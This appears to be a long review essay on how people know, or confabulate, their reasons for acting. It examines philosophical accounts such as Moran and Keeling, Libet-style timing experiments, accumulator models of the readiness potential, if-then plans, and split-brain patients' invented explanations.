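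Some philosophers thought that Anscombe's kind of knowledge counted against Davidson. They argued that people have privileged access to their reasons, and that nobody knows causes in that way. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, lists this among the traditional objections that Davidson answers. Davidson replied that people can be wrong about their reasons. Someone who poisons Charles may want both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way, and may be mistaken about which motive caused the poisoning. Yet Davidson also thought that people usually know their own reasons without evidence or observation, so this knowledge is generally not inductive. He saw no contradiction in knowing a cause without induction, but he did not explain how anyone does it.

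### Inferring one's own reasons

In his self-perception theory, set out most fully in 1972, the psychologist Daryl Bem argued that people learn their own attitudes partly by inferring them from their behaviour and the circumstances in which it happens. For example, a woman might conclude that she likes Thai food because she drives across town for it. Bem held that people are in the position of an outside observer only to the extent that their inner cues are weak, ambiguous or impossible to interpret. His theory therefore allows that someone who is very thirsty can know it without observing her own behaviour.

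The philosopher Peter Carruthers goes further, claiming that people interpret themselves with the same mental faculty that they use to interpret others. On his view, this faculty has direct access to sensations, images and inner speech, but not to the beliefs and decisions behind them. Suppose the woman viewing the flat says to herself, "It's so quiet here." She is aware of the words, but they could express a reason for taking the flat or an idle observation. She has to interpret them, much as the agent would if she had spoken aloud. The interpretation is fast and unconscious, so it seems to her that she simply knows why she likes the flat.

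This account easily explains why people make mistakes about themselves, and it also allows for knowledge. Keeling (2018), in *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge*, lists the extra evidence that inferentialists (philosophers who hold that self-knowledge comes from inference) think people have in their own case, including thoughts, feelings, mental images and theories about how people normally form attitudes. A person with good evidence and a sound theory can correctly infer her reason for acting.

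Inferentialists must explain how people know the evidence they infer from. If someone infers that she likes quiet from a feeling of relief, she must know that she felt relieved. If she inferred that too, she would need further evidence for it. *Knowing Your Evidence* defends an inferentialist account of standing attitudes, such as the belief that Sacramento is the capital of California, which a person has even when asleep. Passing thoughts and feelings need separate treatment. An inferentialist can say that people know these directly, as Carruthers does for sensations and inner speech. This concedes little, because a person can know that she felt relieved without knowing that the relief determined her choice.

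The account also doesn't seem to explain why we expect people to defend their beliefs. When a friend asks a woman why she believes that the last train has gone, he expects her to defend her belief. He would find it very strange if she answered only that her hurried walk suggests she believes it, and that people like her usually rely on timetables. An inferentialist could say that she makes such inferences too quickly to notice them, but that wouldn't explain why he expects a defense.

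### Making up one's mind

Richard Moran makes this expectation central. In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), he argues that a person can find out what she believes by considering the matter itself. Keeling gives the example of being asked what you believe the capital of Nicaragua is. You think about what the capital is, perhaps check the internet or ask a knowledgeable friend, and conclude that it is Managua. You can then say, without having examined your own mind, that you believe it is Managua. You can also say why you believe it, because you have just formed the belief from what you read or heard. Philosophers call this the transparency method because a person looks through the question about her mind to the question about the world.

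On Moran's view, people expect one another "to speak for" their feelings and convictions. Someone who has to look for evidence about her own beliefs has failed to meet this expectation, as well as failing to observe what she believes. Keeling calls views of this type agentialism because they treat believing and intending as things that a person does and is responsible for.

The method works best when the person is making up her mind at that moment. If weighing the website's reliability is what leads her to believe that Managua is the capital, she doesn't need to search for her reason afterwards. Even here, the weighing must actually have produced the belief. She might have come to believe it whatever the website said, in which case her review of the evidence would have made no difference.

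The method can badly mislead a person who is explaining something she has already done. Suppose a woman takes a flat in March because it is cheap. By June she has a better salary and a job that requires a lot of sleep, so she now cares most about the quiet. When a friend asks why she chose the flat, she thinks about what is good about it and says she chose it for the quiet. She has correctly reported the reason she now endorses, but not the reason she acted on. She could not discover the mistake by this method, because she has considered only the merits of the flat.

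Moran could reply that her preference for the flat now rests on the quiet, whatever it rested on in March, and he may well be right. If a nightclub opened next door in July, she might move out, although noise would not have stopped her from signing the lease. Anyone asking whether her reason was the cause therefore has to specify whether they mean the cause of her preference in March or of her preference now. Giving a reason may even help make it a cause from then on, so an experimenter who tests it afterwards could wrongly conclude that it had been the cause all along.

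The method also doesn't suit every preference. Keeling accepts that "no reason" can be a good answer to why someone wants a Bakewell tart, or prefers chocolate cheesecake to strawberry. If she weighs up the merits of chocolate anyway, she may come up with reasons for a craving that has none.

### Knowing reasons directly

In her doctoral thesis, *Knowing Our Reasons*, Keeling (2018) argues that people know their own motivating reasons in a distinctive, first-person way. In her opening example, she is in a supermarket and tells her friend Lizzy that she believes it will be sunny at the weekend because the clouds look fine. Lizzy knows this only because Keeling has told her, whereas Keeling doesn't seem to need to listen to her own words or watch herself reach for the sunblock to know it.

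Keeling also makes a large concession to the inferentialists. She accepts that the low-level processing behind self-knowledge resembles the processing behind knowledge of other people. But she argues that the person herself considers what justifies the belief, and that this allows the person to state her motivating reason. Keeling compares this to perception, where the low-level processing may be inferential even though the person simply sees what is in front of her.

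Keeling also makes a stronger claim, that anyone who has a motivating reason must be in a position to know that she has it. Confabulation does not refute this, because a person who confabulates reports a reason she did not have, and Keeling's claim is only about reasons a person does have. Hume's bereaved man is a better counterexample, because his vanity keeps him from seeing that he is partly grieving for a lost patron. Keeling could reply that he is in a position to know this even though he does not know it. Her claim would then be hard to test, since a more honest person might have noticed nearly any hidden motive.

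Cox (2018), in *Knowing why*, also defends non-inferential knowledge of why we act and hold attitudes. Nisbett and Wilson concluded from people's mistaken explanations that people reach such explanations by inference. Cox argues that the findings do not adequately support this conclusion, because Nisbett and Wilson overlooked another way to explain them, on which the knowledge is non-inferential. This criticism is fair, since wrong answers show that people's method failed but don't by themselves show which method they used. It does not make the answers more trustworthy, however, because a method that often goes wrong is unreliable whether or not it involves inference.

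Keeling's account shares a difficulty with Moran's. Thinking about what justifies a choice will bring plausible justifications to mind whether or not they influenced the choice. The method gives knowledge only if something connects the justification that comes to mind with the one that moved the person, and on Keeling's account the low-level processing would have to do this. The report is grounded if that processing responds to the actual cause, but not if it responds only to what would be a good reason, even when the person makes no conscious inference and feels quite sure.

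### The argument from confabulation

Inferentialists often appeal to people who give false reasons without knowing it. The usual example is Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who explained their preference among identical stockings by features such as knit and weave. Their argument can take this form:

1. People sometimes sincerely report reasons that played no part in what they did or preferred.
2. They can't have found those reasons by introspection, because there were no such reasons to find, so they must have inferred them.
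3. To the person, these false reports feel just like true ones.
4. If two reports feel the same, the same process probably produced both.
5. So people probably infer their reasons even when they report them correctly.

Constantine Sandis's work suggests a way of resisting the first premise. Sandis distinguishes the reason for which someone acts from other things that motivate her. The smell of fresh bread may bring a man into a shop, but it isn't his reason for buying a loaf. An advertisement showing beautiful people on a yacht may lead him to buy a particular rum, but his reason is that the rum will be good. As Bortolotti allows, the stockings may be such a case if their position made one pair look brighter. We can defend some reports this way, but not Ruth's, because noise had no effect on her choices.

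The fourth premise is much weaker. A person who hallucinates a dagger may have an experience just like seeing one, but it doesn't follow that people never see daggers. False memories can be as vivid as true ones, yet people still remember things. Similarly, people might be able to introspect their reasons even if they sometimes get them wrong. This possibility also weakens the second premise, since a false report might come from faulty introspection rather than inference.

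An inferentialist can fairly answer that we have independent evidence that people see. We can put a dagger on a table and compare what people report with their eyes open and closed. A defender of introspection needs similar evidence that people sometimes know their reasons in a way observers can't. Without it, the simpler explanation is that a single process produces both the true and the false reports. But simplicity is only a modest advantage, because the argument offers no direct evidence about how people arrive at the true reports.

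Even if the argument as a whole fails, the third premise would still mean that people can't use the feeling of knowing to tell true reports from false ones, because both feel the same. Hume's paralysed man was in a similar position. A woman might know her reason by introspection on one occasion and make it up on the next, and be equally confident both times.

Keeling explains confabulation differently. She argues that people believe they are obliged to know the reasons for their attitudes and to explain their attitudes by those reasons. Suppose someone prefers a branded yogurt to the supermarket's own, and says this is because the advertising made it look like something sophisticated people eat. Even if that were true, Keeling thinks, we would feel that something was wrong with the preference. We expect to hear about the flavour. People want to meet this obligation, so when they have no reason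 to report, they come up with one.

She suggests that this happens through a kind of self-deception that Mele describes, in which a desire affects how someone handles evidence. A shopper who wants to have had a reason gives too much weight to the thought that sheerness would be a good one. He ignores that the stockings look the same to him and that he does not remember comparing them.

A simpler theory is that people confabulate because they are embarrassed to say "I don't know". Keeling objects that people still confabulated when Timothy Wilson and his colleagues asked them to think about their reasons and told them beforehand that nobody would read what they wrote. This counts against the theory that people confabulate to impress a particular listener. It is weaker evidence against embarrassment in general, since someone used to explaining herself to others may do the same when she is alone.

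Keeling's main evidence against the inferentialists is that people seem readier to invent reasons for themselves than for others. Malle, Knobe and Nelson (2007) asked people to explain what they and their opponents had done in a recent conflict with a partner, friend or parent. Other participants explained the same behaviour using those people's accounts. The people involved gave more motivating reasons, while the observers gave more background causes. In an experiment by Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), pairs of people took a test of "social intelligence", and the experimenters told one that she had done well and the other that she had done badly. Those told they had done well thought more highly of the test. When the experimenters described this bias, people were more likely to see it in their partner's opinion than in their own. Emily Pronin and Matthew Kugler later gave some participants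 a report of what their partner had been thinking, and it made hardly any difference. Keeling takes this to show that people don't judge themselves more kindly merely because they have more evidence about their own thoughts.

These results fit her explanation, but they don't test it closely. Malle and his colleagues did not check whether the reasons people gave were false, and Keeling admits that nobody has directly tested whether people confabulate more readily about themselves than about others. An inferentialist could also explain the difference by saying that people interpret themselves with the same faculty they use for others but with more generous assumptions, as Hume's remarks on vanity would lead one to expect.

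Keeling acknowledges that her explanation is compatible with inferentialism, since a desire to have had a reason could work by distorting an inference. She also argues for agentialism. If nearly everyone assumes that people ought to know their reasons, she says, the most charitable view is that they really ought to, and agentialists are the ones who would predict such an obligation. This is the least secure part of her case. People could share a mistaken expectation about self-knowledge, and even a genuine obligation to know one's reasons would not show that people can meet it.

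Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini takes the idea of justification further in "Confabulating Reasons" (2020). She argues that people who confabulate are mostly giving arguments for their attitudes, not trying to describe their own psychology. These arguments come from a reasoning faculty whose function is to justify those attitudes. Keeling, by contrast, holds that confabulators want to have known their reasons and deceive themselves about them. If Ganapini is right, the argument from confabulation is much weaker, because we can learn little from a bad justification about how people find their motives when they are trying to.

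But this would also make ordinary answers to "why?" less informative, since many of them would be justifications like the one Bortolotti's imaginary shopper Swati gives. People also probably don't always separate justifying a choice from explaining it. Someone who justifies choosing a flat by saying it is quiet will often go on to predict that she would have refused a noisy one. An experimenter could ask for that prediction directly, instead of asking "why?", and then offer her a noisy flat.

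## Brain timing and the causal role of conscious intention

Hume doubted that anyone feels the will's power over the body, but he still counted acts of will among the causes of movement. The English biologist Thomas Henry Huxley denied that they are causes. In "On the Hypothesis that Animals are Automata" (1874), he compared consciousness to a steam engine's whistle, which the engine produces but which does nothing to drive the wheels. He gave the example of a frog with a severed spinal cord, which presumably feels nothing in its hind legs but still uses a hind foot to wipe away acid put on its skin. Huxley concluded that even purposeful movements do not require consciousness, and he extended this to people. He thought that what a person feels as an act of will is a sign of the brain state that causes the movement, and has no effect of its own. Philosophers call this view epiphenomenalism.

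The frog shows at most that a movement can look purposeful without consciousness. Consciousness might still affect movement when it is present. Psychologists have since looked for better evidence in people. Some have tried to show that the feeling of willing an act can be mistaken, and others have compared the timing of that feeling with the timing of brain activity.

### Inferring that one willed an act

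Wegner and Wheatley (1999), in *Apparent Mental Causation*, argue that people infer that they willed an act in much the same way as they infer that one billiard ball moved another. They ask the reader to imagine looking at a tree on a windless day and thinking that a certain branch is about to move. It moves, and later the same thing happens again. Anyone would begin to feel that she was moving the branch. She would not feel this if the branch moved before she thought of it, if something else moved instead, or if she saw a lumberjack shaking the tree. On their theory, a person feels that she willed an act when a thought of the act comes just before it (priority), the thought matches the act (consistency), and no other cause is obvious (exclusivity). The philosopher Nahmias (2005) notes that the inference is supposed to be unconscious, so it doesn't feel like an inference to the person making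 it.

They tested priority with 51 students in an experiment they called "I Spy". Each student sat opposite someone who seemed to be another participant but was working for the experimenters. Both rested their fingertips on a small board mounted on a computer mouse, and together they moved a cursor in slow circles over a picture of about 50 small objects, including a swan and a plastic dinosaur. About every 30 seconds, the student heard music through headphones, the signal to stop the cursor. The student then marked a line running from "I allowed the stop to happen" to "I intended to make the stop", and the experimenters converted the mark to a score from 0 to 100.

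The student also heard a word on each trial. On four trials, the experimenters secretly told their confederate to steer the cursor to a particular object and stop there. The student heard the name of that object 30 seconds before the stop, 5 seconds before, 1 second before or 1 second after. Students claimed more intention when they heard the word 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop than when they heard it 30 seconds before or 1 second after. At 5 seconds and 1 second before, their scores were similar to the average of 56 on trials when the confederate let them choose where to stop.

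Hearing "swan" might have made the students steer towards the swan. Wegner and Wheatley checked this on the free trials. Students stopped 7.6 centimetres from an object on average when they had heard its name, and 7.8 centimetres when they had heard the name of something not in the picture, a difference that could easily be chance. The main result is less solid. The confederate often failed to force the stop cleanly, which left only 27 to 40 usable scores for each timing, and only eight students had usable scores for all four. The effect of timing was statistically significant, but not by much.

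It is also unclear what the students meant by their scores. Many said afterwards that they had searched the picture for the objects they heard named. A student who was looking for the swan and felt the cursor stop on it may truthfully say that she intended to stop there, even though her intention didn't cause the stop, and she wasn't asked what did. She was also moving the board with someone else, so she may have thought that they made the stop together. To show that she was wrong about causation, the experimenters would have had to ask her whether her own hand stopped the cursor.

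Wegner and Fuller found the opposite mistake. They had students place their fingers under a partner's, and told them to sense the partner's tiny finger movements and press "yes" or "no" on the partner's behalf. The students heard easy questions, such as whether Washington is the capital of the United States, and believed that the partner heard them too, but the partner heard nothing. The students answered correctly 87% of the time, but credited the partner with 37% of the influence on the answers.

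These experiments suggest that people can feel responsible for too much or too little. Wegner and Wheatley accept that the feeling probably matches the real cause some of the time, and that it can be a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the mind is causing the action. They also call it an error to believe that conscious thoughts cause actions, but their experiments don't support this stronger claim. As with Hume's paralysed man, a mistaken feeling of control on one occasion doesn't show that conscious thoughts have no effect on other occasions.

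### Libet's clock

Wegner and Wheatley found their most compelling evidence in the work of the neurologist Benjamin Libet. In the 1960s, Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke discovered the readiness potential, a slow electrical shift that scalp electrodes detect before a voluntary movement. According to the website Information Philosopher, the neurobiologist John Eccles guessed that a person must become conscious of the intention to act before this potential begins, and Libet decided to test the guess.

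Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, relied mainly on five students. Each student watched a spot of light circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds, so each of the dial's sixty "seconds" lasted about 43 milliseconds. After one full turn, the student flexed the fingers or wrist of his right hand whenever he felt like it. The researchers asked students to let the urge appear on its own, without planning. Forearm electrodes recorded when the muscle became active, and scalp electrodes recorded the readiness potential. After each movement, the student reported where the spot had been when he first became aware of wanting to move.

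The readiness potential is too faint to pick out reliably from a single recording, so the researchers aligned recordings to the moment the muscle became active and averaged 40 at a time. In most series in which students reported no planning, the main shift in the potential began on average 535 milliseconds before the movement. The students reported feeling the urge to move 192 milliseconds before the movement, a gap of 343 milliseconds. When they reported some planning, the potential began about a second before the movement and the gap was roughly 800 milliseconds. In five other unplanned series, the average gap was only 87 milliseconds by the same measure. Libet and his colleagues concluded that the brain can begin a voluntary act before the person is aware of deciding to do it.

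They also measured how accurately the students used the clock. When the students timed a faint pulse to the hand, they placed it 47 milliseconds too early on average. When they timed the movement itself, they reported moving 86 milliseconds before the muscle became active. These errors are too small to explain a gap of 343 milliseconds, and correcting the reported time of the urge for the pulse error would usually widen the gap. But this correction assumes that people misjudge the time of an urge by as much as they misjudge the time of a pulse. In *Decoding time from space*, a review of experiments with such clocks, Han, Steinborn and Cao (2026) point out that experimenters can't check the reported time of an intention as they can check that of a sound. They also report that the speed of the pointer shifts people's answers, and they question whether an intention happens at a single moment.

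Averaging causes a different problem, because an early onset in the average doesn't show that brain activity came before the urge every time. Suppose the shift began a second before the movement in half of the 40 movements, and only 200 milliseconds before it in the other half. The average would still start to rise about a second before the movement.

Libet proposed that conscious will can still veto an urge after a person becomes aware of it, and his students occasionally reported urges that they hadn't acted on. But Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, cite evidence that people can't stop a movement in roughly the last 200 milliseconds before it starts, which is about when Libet's students said they first noticed the urge. Taken at face value, the two figures leave almost no time for a veto. Libet's clock isn't accurate enough to settle whether people have time,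 and even if they do, unconscious brain activity might also come before the decision to veto.

### Predicting a choice seconds ahead

Chun Siong Soon, Marcel Brass and colleagues (2008), in *Unconscious Determinants of Free Decisions in the Human Brain*, looked for much earlier signs of a choice. Volunteers in a brain scanner pressed a left or right button whenever they liked while a series of letters appeared on a screen. They reported which letter had been showing when they decided. A computer program, trained on scans from other trials, used activity near the front of the brain to predict which button a volunteer would press. It did better than chance about seven seconds before the reported time of the decision. The brain activity probably occurred even earlier, because the scanner measures blood flow, which responds slowly.

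The program was right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This looks more like a slight leaning towards one button than a decision already made. Lages and Jaworska (2012) predicted such choices about equally well from a volunteer's previous button presses, without brain scans. People are bad at choosing at random, and the early activity may partly reflect habits such as switching buttons after two presses on the same side.

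An early leaning could still be an actual cause of a choice. A slight leaning toward the left button may lead someone to press it when she would otherwise have pressed the right one. Soon and his colleagues couldn't test this because they recorded the leaning without altering it.

### Noise that looks like preparation

Libet treated the start of the readiness potential as the moment when the brain begins to initiate the movement. Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene challenged this assumption in 2012 with what they called a stochastic accumulator model. They proposed that when somebody is free to move at any time, activity in the motor system drifts up and down at random, and the person moves when it happens to cross a threshold. If *x* is the level of activity, the model gives its change over a short time *dt* as

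*dx* = (*I* − *kx*) *dt* + *cξ*√*dt*

Here *I* is a weak, constant push towards moving that comes from the instruction to move at some point. The term *kx* is a leak that pulls the activity back down, more strongly the higher it gets. The last term is noise, where *ξ* is a new random number at each step and *c* sets the size of the noise.

Gavenas and colleagues reuse the 2012 values (*I* = 0.11, *k* = 0.5, *c* = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.298). Without noise, the activity would rise until the push and the leak balanced at 0.11 ÷ 0.5 = 0.22, then stay there, below the threshold, so the person would never move. The noise makes the activity wander around 0.22 with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so it soon reaches 0.298 by chance. The instruction ensures that the person will move before long, and the noise determines exactly when.

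The model produces something like a readiness potential because of how researchers select and align the recordings. If someone films the sea at a harbour wall and averages only the few seconds before each wave that splashes over the top, the water will seem to rise smoothly towards the splash. The average leaves out the many other waves that rose just as far and then fell back. Researchers make a similar selection when they average the seconds before each movement, so they see a build-up that starts a second or more beforehand, even if nothing that early had determined that the person would move.

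On this model, the decision comes when the activity crosses the threshold. According to the review *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement*, the model's proponents place the crossing about 150 milliseconds before the movement, near the time when people report becoming aware of deciding. The model therefore removes Libet's reason for thinking that the brain decides a third of a second before the person knows. But it doesn't show that the conscious decision causes the movement, because crossing the threshold might produce both the movement and the feeling of deciding.

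Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, argue that a signal that climbs steadily, at a speed that varies from trial to trial, could explain much of the same evidence as the accumulator model. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, let people skip a long wait for a stimulus either when they chose or when told to. Before the skips they chose, brain activity became more similar from trial to trial, which suggests a consistent process of preparation. The researchers could fit this to an accumulator model only by assuming that the noise shrinks before a self-initiated act. In *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice*, researchers could use brain recordings to predict a mouse's lever pulls three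 to five seconds ahead, which suggests that more than noise is involved in mice too.

Whichever model is right, people are unaware of much of what determines when they make such movements. Han and colleagues describe a study in which people were more likely to press a key while breathing out. Those people would be unlikely to give their breathing as a reason for pressing when they did.

### Asking people before they move

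In Libet's experiment, people had to remember an urge after acting on it, and having just moved may have affected what they remembered. Other researchers have interrupted people at random moments and asked whether they were already preparing to move. Some found that the readiness potential before the interruption was larger when people answered yes, which suggests that people can be conscious of the preparation as it builds.

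Gavenas and colleagues suspected that some movements in these studies were already too far advanced to stop. They asked 24 students to wait about three seconds and then press the space bar whenever they liked. If a tone sounded first, the students had to hold still and say whether they had been preparing to move. After 24% of the tones, a student still pressed the bar within 200 milliseconds, which the researchers counted as a failure to inhibit. The students said yes after 27% of the tones, no after 40%, and were unsure after the rest.

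A clear readiness potential came before the failures to inhibit. When the researchers excluded these failures, the potential was about the same size whether the students said yes or no. The data from the 20 students with usable recordings were about eleven times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. When the researchers counted the failures as yes answers, the difference reappeared. This is good evidence that the early part of the potential isn't the start of a conscious intention, at least in this task.

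The students' answers weren't random, however. They were more likely to say yes when the tone came later, when they were also more likely to be about to move. Gavenas and colleagues compared several computer models of how the students might have produced their answers. The best-fitting model combined the noisy accumulator with answers that depended on whether activity was rising or falling just after the tone. If this is right, a student who says "yes, I was preparing" checks her motor system when she hears the tone and reports what she finds as though it had been there before, rather than reporting an intention she was already aware of. Her report would still be grounded, because the state of her motor system produces it, but it would be wrong about when she became aware of that state. Gavenas and colleagues concede that answers with no connection to the readiness potential would fit the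 recordings equally well.

Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard (2026), in *Action fluency and conscious intention*, reached a different result using a task that gave people something specific to intend. Across two experiments, 51 people typed as many words as they could from a category such as animals. A tone sometimes interrupted them between words, and they then said whether they had been about to type another word and, if so, which one. The researchers estimated that people became aware of their intentions more than a second before typing. Brain activity resembling a readiness potential was also stronger before the tone when people said they had been about to type.

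Some of these people may have been too close to typing to stop, as in the earlier studies. Huang and colleagues discarded answers other than yes or no, which were often the next word, but these were only about 2% of answers in the experiment that recorded brain activity. The tasks may also explain the difference. Someone who has just thought of "giraffe" has a definite thing to do and can say what it is, while someone waiting to press a space bar has little to be aware of until she presses it. If so, the 200 milliseconds that Libet's students reported may apply to urges with almost no content, but not to intentions in general.

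### Changing the intention

Timing experiments don't change people's intentions, so they can't show what would have happened if someone had intended something else. Psychologists who study health and exercise have tested this directly. In *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran (2006) combined 47 experiments in which a treatment had strengthened people's intentions compared with a control group. The treatments changed average intentions by 0.66 standard deviations (*d*) and average later behaviour by 0.36. An effect of 0.36 means that the average treated person did more of the behaviour than about 64% of the control group, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

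Changing people's intentions seems to change what they do, though by less than one might expect. But the experiments don't isolate intention perfectly. A frightening leaflet about heart disease may strengthen someone's intention to exercise, but it may also make her anxious whenever she sits down, and the anxiety could get her moving even if her intention had no effect.

Experiments on if-then plans come closer to showing that conscious intentions affect action. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer proposed that people act on their goals more often if they also decide when and where they will act, as in "If it is Monday and I have finished work, then I will go to the gym." Milne, Orbell and Sheeran (2002) gave two groups of students material meant to motivate them to exercise. The groups differed only in that one was also asked to plan a time and place. In the following week, 91% of the planners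 exercised, compared with 35% of those who received the material alone, which was no better than the 38% in a control group.

Most effects are smaller than this. In *The When and How of Planning* (2024), Sheeran, Olivia Listrom and Gollwitzer combined 642 tests of if-then plans and found average effects between *d* = 0.27 and *d* = 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. The plans worked better when people were strongly motivated and when they rehearsed them.

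These results also complicate Wegner's theory. Wegner and Wheatley mention Gollwitzer's suggestion that an if-then plan may later run automatically. The woman finishes work on Monday and heads for the gym without thinking about it, and so without much feeling of willing it. She is going because of a plan she consciously made the week before, and without that plan she might well have gone home. Yet if we judged by her feeling of will, we would conclude that conscious thought had little to do with her trip. The feeling of will can therefore lead people to underestimate the effect of their conscious thoughts as well as overestimate it.

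Huxley could accept all of this. He would say that the plan stored in the woman's brain took her to the gym, while her awareness of making it did nothing. The experiments can't refute him, because they change the content of an intention and the experience of having it at the same time. To separate the two, a researcher would have to give two groups the same plan but make only one group aware of it. It is hard to see how anyone could give a person a plan as specific as "if I pass the pharmacy on Friday, I will buy plasters" without her noticing. If people can only form such plans consciously, that is some evidence that consciousness matters, but it isn't conclusive, since the brain processes needed for planning might always come with awareness.

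Even if Huxley is right, the woman can truthfully say that she went to the gym because she had planned to, as long as the plan affected whether she went.

### Choices that have reasons

Libet's students had no reason to flex a wrist at one moment rather than half a second later. In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019) asked whether his finding extends to choices that people make for reasons. Participants pressed a left or right key to choose between two charities. In some trials, the charity they picked could receive $1,000, so the choice mattered. In others, the two charities would share the money equally whichever key they pressed, so the choice was arbitrary. The readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices but was absent before those that mattered.

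The researchers' explanation draws on the accumulator model. When a person has no reason to prefer either key, random fluctuations determine which one she presses, and the readiness potential reflects those fluctuations. When she cares which charity gets the money, her view of the charities determines her choice. This is good reason not to generalise from wrist movements to choices about jobs or flats. It doesn't show that conscious reasoning produced the donations, because unconscious processes could also have compared the charities, and electrodes on the scalp might not detect them.

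Even Libet's students had a reason to move, since he had asked them to. Cheron and Cebolla (2026), in *The performance of mind*, point out that the students had consciously decided to move before the readiness potential began, and that only their awareness of the movement's exact timing came late. Shum, Galang and Brass (2025), in *Moderate manipulation to somatosensory feedback does not affect Libet-style intentional action*, describe a version of the accumulator model that includes this earlier step. In this version, before activity starts to accumulate, people use the instructions to set how quickly it will build up and how high the threshold is. A student who said he moved because Libet asked him to would be giving an actual cause, since he would have sat still without the request, and Libet's recordings don't undermine that explanation.

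A timing experiment on the woman who took the quiet flat would have the same limits. If she wore electrodes while signing the lease, and activity in her motor cortex began half a second before she felt the urge to pick up the pen, she would learn something surprising about when she feels such urges. But she had spent the previous week thinking about noise, rent and the walk to work, and that thinking could have caused the activity. The electrodes would also record the same half-second gap whether she chose the flat for its quiet or for its rent.

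## Neurological patients who explain acts they did not start

Researchers know what caused an act when they supply the cause themselves, whereas recordings of brain activity can't show which reason moved someone. The best-known cases involve patients who have had surgery to disconnect their brain hemispheres. A researcher can prompt an act through one hemisphere and then ask the patient, who speaks using the other, why he did it.

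### The claw and the shovel

The corpus callosum, a thick band of nerve fibres, joins the left and right hemispheres. Surgeons sometimes cut it in people with severe epilepsy to keep seizures from spreading across the brain. These "split-brain" patients seem ordinary in social situations. According to *The corpus callosum and creativity revisited*, both hemispheres have the same information in most everyday situations, so only sensitive tests reveal what the operation changed.

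The right hemisphere receives whatever appears to the left of the point a person is looking at, and it controls the fingers of the left hand. The left hemisphere receives what appears on the right, controls the right hand and, in most people, produces speech. To show words to only one hemisphere, LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977), in *A Divided Mind*, had a patient look at a dot and flashed words to one side of it for 100 to 150 milliseconds, too briefly for him to turn his eyes towards them. When a picture appears on the left, a split-brain patient typically says he saw nothing, yet he can point to a matching object. *Split-Brain* (De Haan and colleagues, 2020) describes a patient, Joe, whose left hand drew a cowboy hat after the word "Texas" appeared on his left. His comments showed no insight into why he had drawn it.

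In *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998), the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga describes a test that he and Joseph LeDoux gave to another patient. They showed a chicken's claw to the patient's left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right, then asked him to choose related pictures from a set. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left to a shovel, both sensible matches. When they asked why his left hand was pointing to the shovel, he began, according to *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies*, "Oh, that's simple." He said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

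He had picked the shovel with his left hand because of the snow scene, but the hemisphere that produced his speech had received no information about snow. He could see his hand on the shovel and remembered the claw, and he gave an answer that connected the two.

The patient was a teenager known as P.S., whom Gazzaniga and LeDoux were studying in 1976, as Gazzaniga recalls in History News Network's *The brain privileges storytelling*. Gazzaniga has also described flashing the word "walk" to P.S.'s right hemisphere. P.S. stood up and began to leave the van where they were testing him. When Gazzaniga asked where he was going, he said he was going into the house to get a Coke. This answer looks more like an ordinary motivating reason than the answer about the shed, since it gives something he wanted and a way to get it. He may have wanted a Coke by the time he answered. But presumably he would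 have stayed in his chair if the word had not appeared, and he didn't mention it.

A patient can also explain a feeling wrongly. Nicholson's *Of Two Minds, One Consciousness* recounts a test in which a patient denied seeing anything but felt upset and blamed the experimenter. The patient was probably right about being upset and wrong only about the cause, as Nisbett and Wilson would expect.

### The interpreter

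Gazzaniga proposed that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a mechanism that constructs explanations of events, including the person's own behaviour, from whatever information reaches it. He applies this idea to people in general, not only patients, and calls the interpreter "a very powerful force in the human condition" in Big Think's *A Tale of Two Brains, Coherent and Unified*.

Gazzaniga's evidence for the wider claim includes a guessing game that George Wolford studied. A light appears at the top of a screen 80% of the time and at the bottom 20% of the time, in random order. Anyone who always guesses "top" will be right 80% of the time. Most people look for a pattern and are right only 68% of the time, the score they would get by guessing "top" at random on 80% of turns (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Gazzaniga reports that split-brain patients keep choosing the top when they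 play using the right hemisphere, but when they use the left they look for a pattern and can always offer a theory about it. This is some evidence that people use the left hemisphere to look for order even where there is none. But the patients' theories are about a light rather than their own actions, and a person who invents patterns in a random sequence might still know why she chose her flat.

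The shovel case is more directly relevant. An observer who had seen the claw and watched both hands point could have given the same explanation as P.S., so P.S. needed only self-inference to produce it. He was also fluent and, as far as anyone could tell, sincere. A person can therefore readily explain his own act without any access to its cause, and his manner may not reveal that he lacks this access.

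It is much harder to say how people arrive at true explanations. P.S. gave one in the same reply when he said that his right hand chose the chicken because of the claw. He may have remembered seeing the claw and looking for something to go with it, and inferred only the reason for the shovel. Or he may have inferred both reasons. His reply fits either possibility, which is the weakness in the philosophical argument from confabulation.

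The case also doesn't show how often people with intact brains give false reasons for their actions. The researchers deliberately kept information from P.S.'s speech areas that they would normally have received, so his errors don't show that people's explanations are usually wrong. Measuring how often ordinary people make such errors takes experiments on ordinary people, such as those that secretly switch what a person chose.

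### Moving people with an electrode

Surgeons sometimes stimulate the brain of an awake patient to learn which areas they must not damage. When the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated the area that controls the hand, his patients' hands moved. The patients would tell him, "I didn't do that. You did," rather than invent a reason for the movement. Wegner and Wheatley's theory predicts this, because the patients had no thought of moving beforehand and knew that Penfield was using an electrode.

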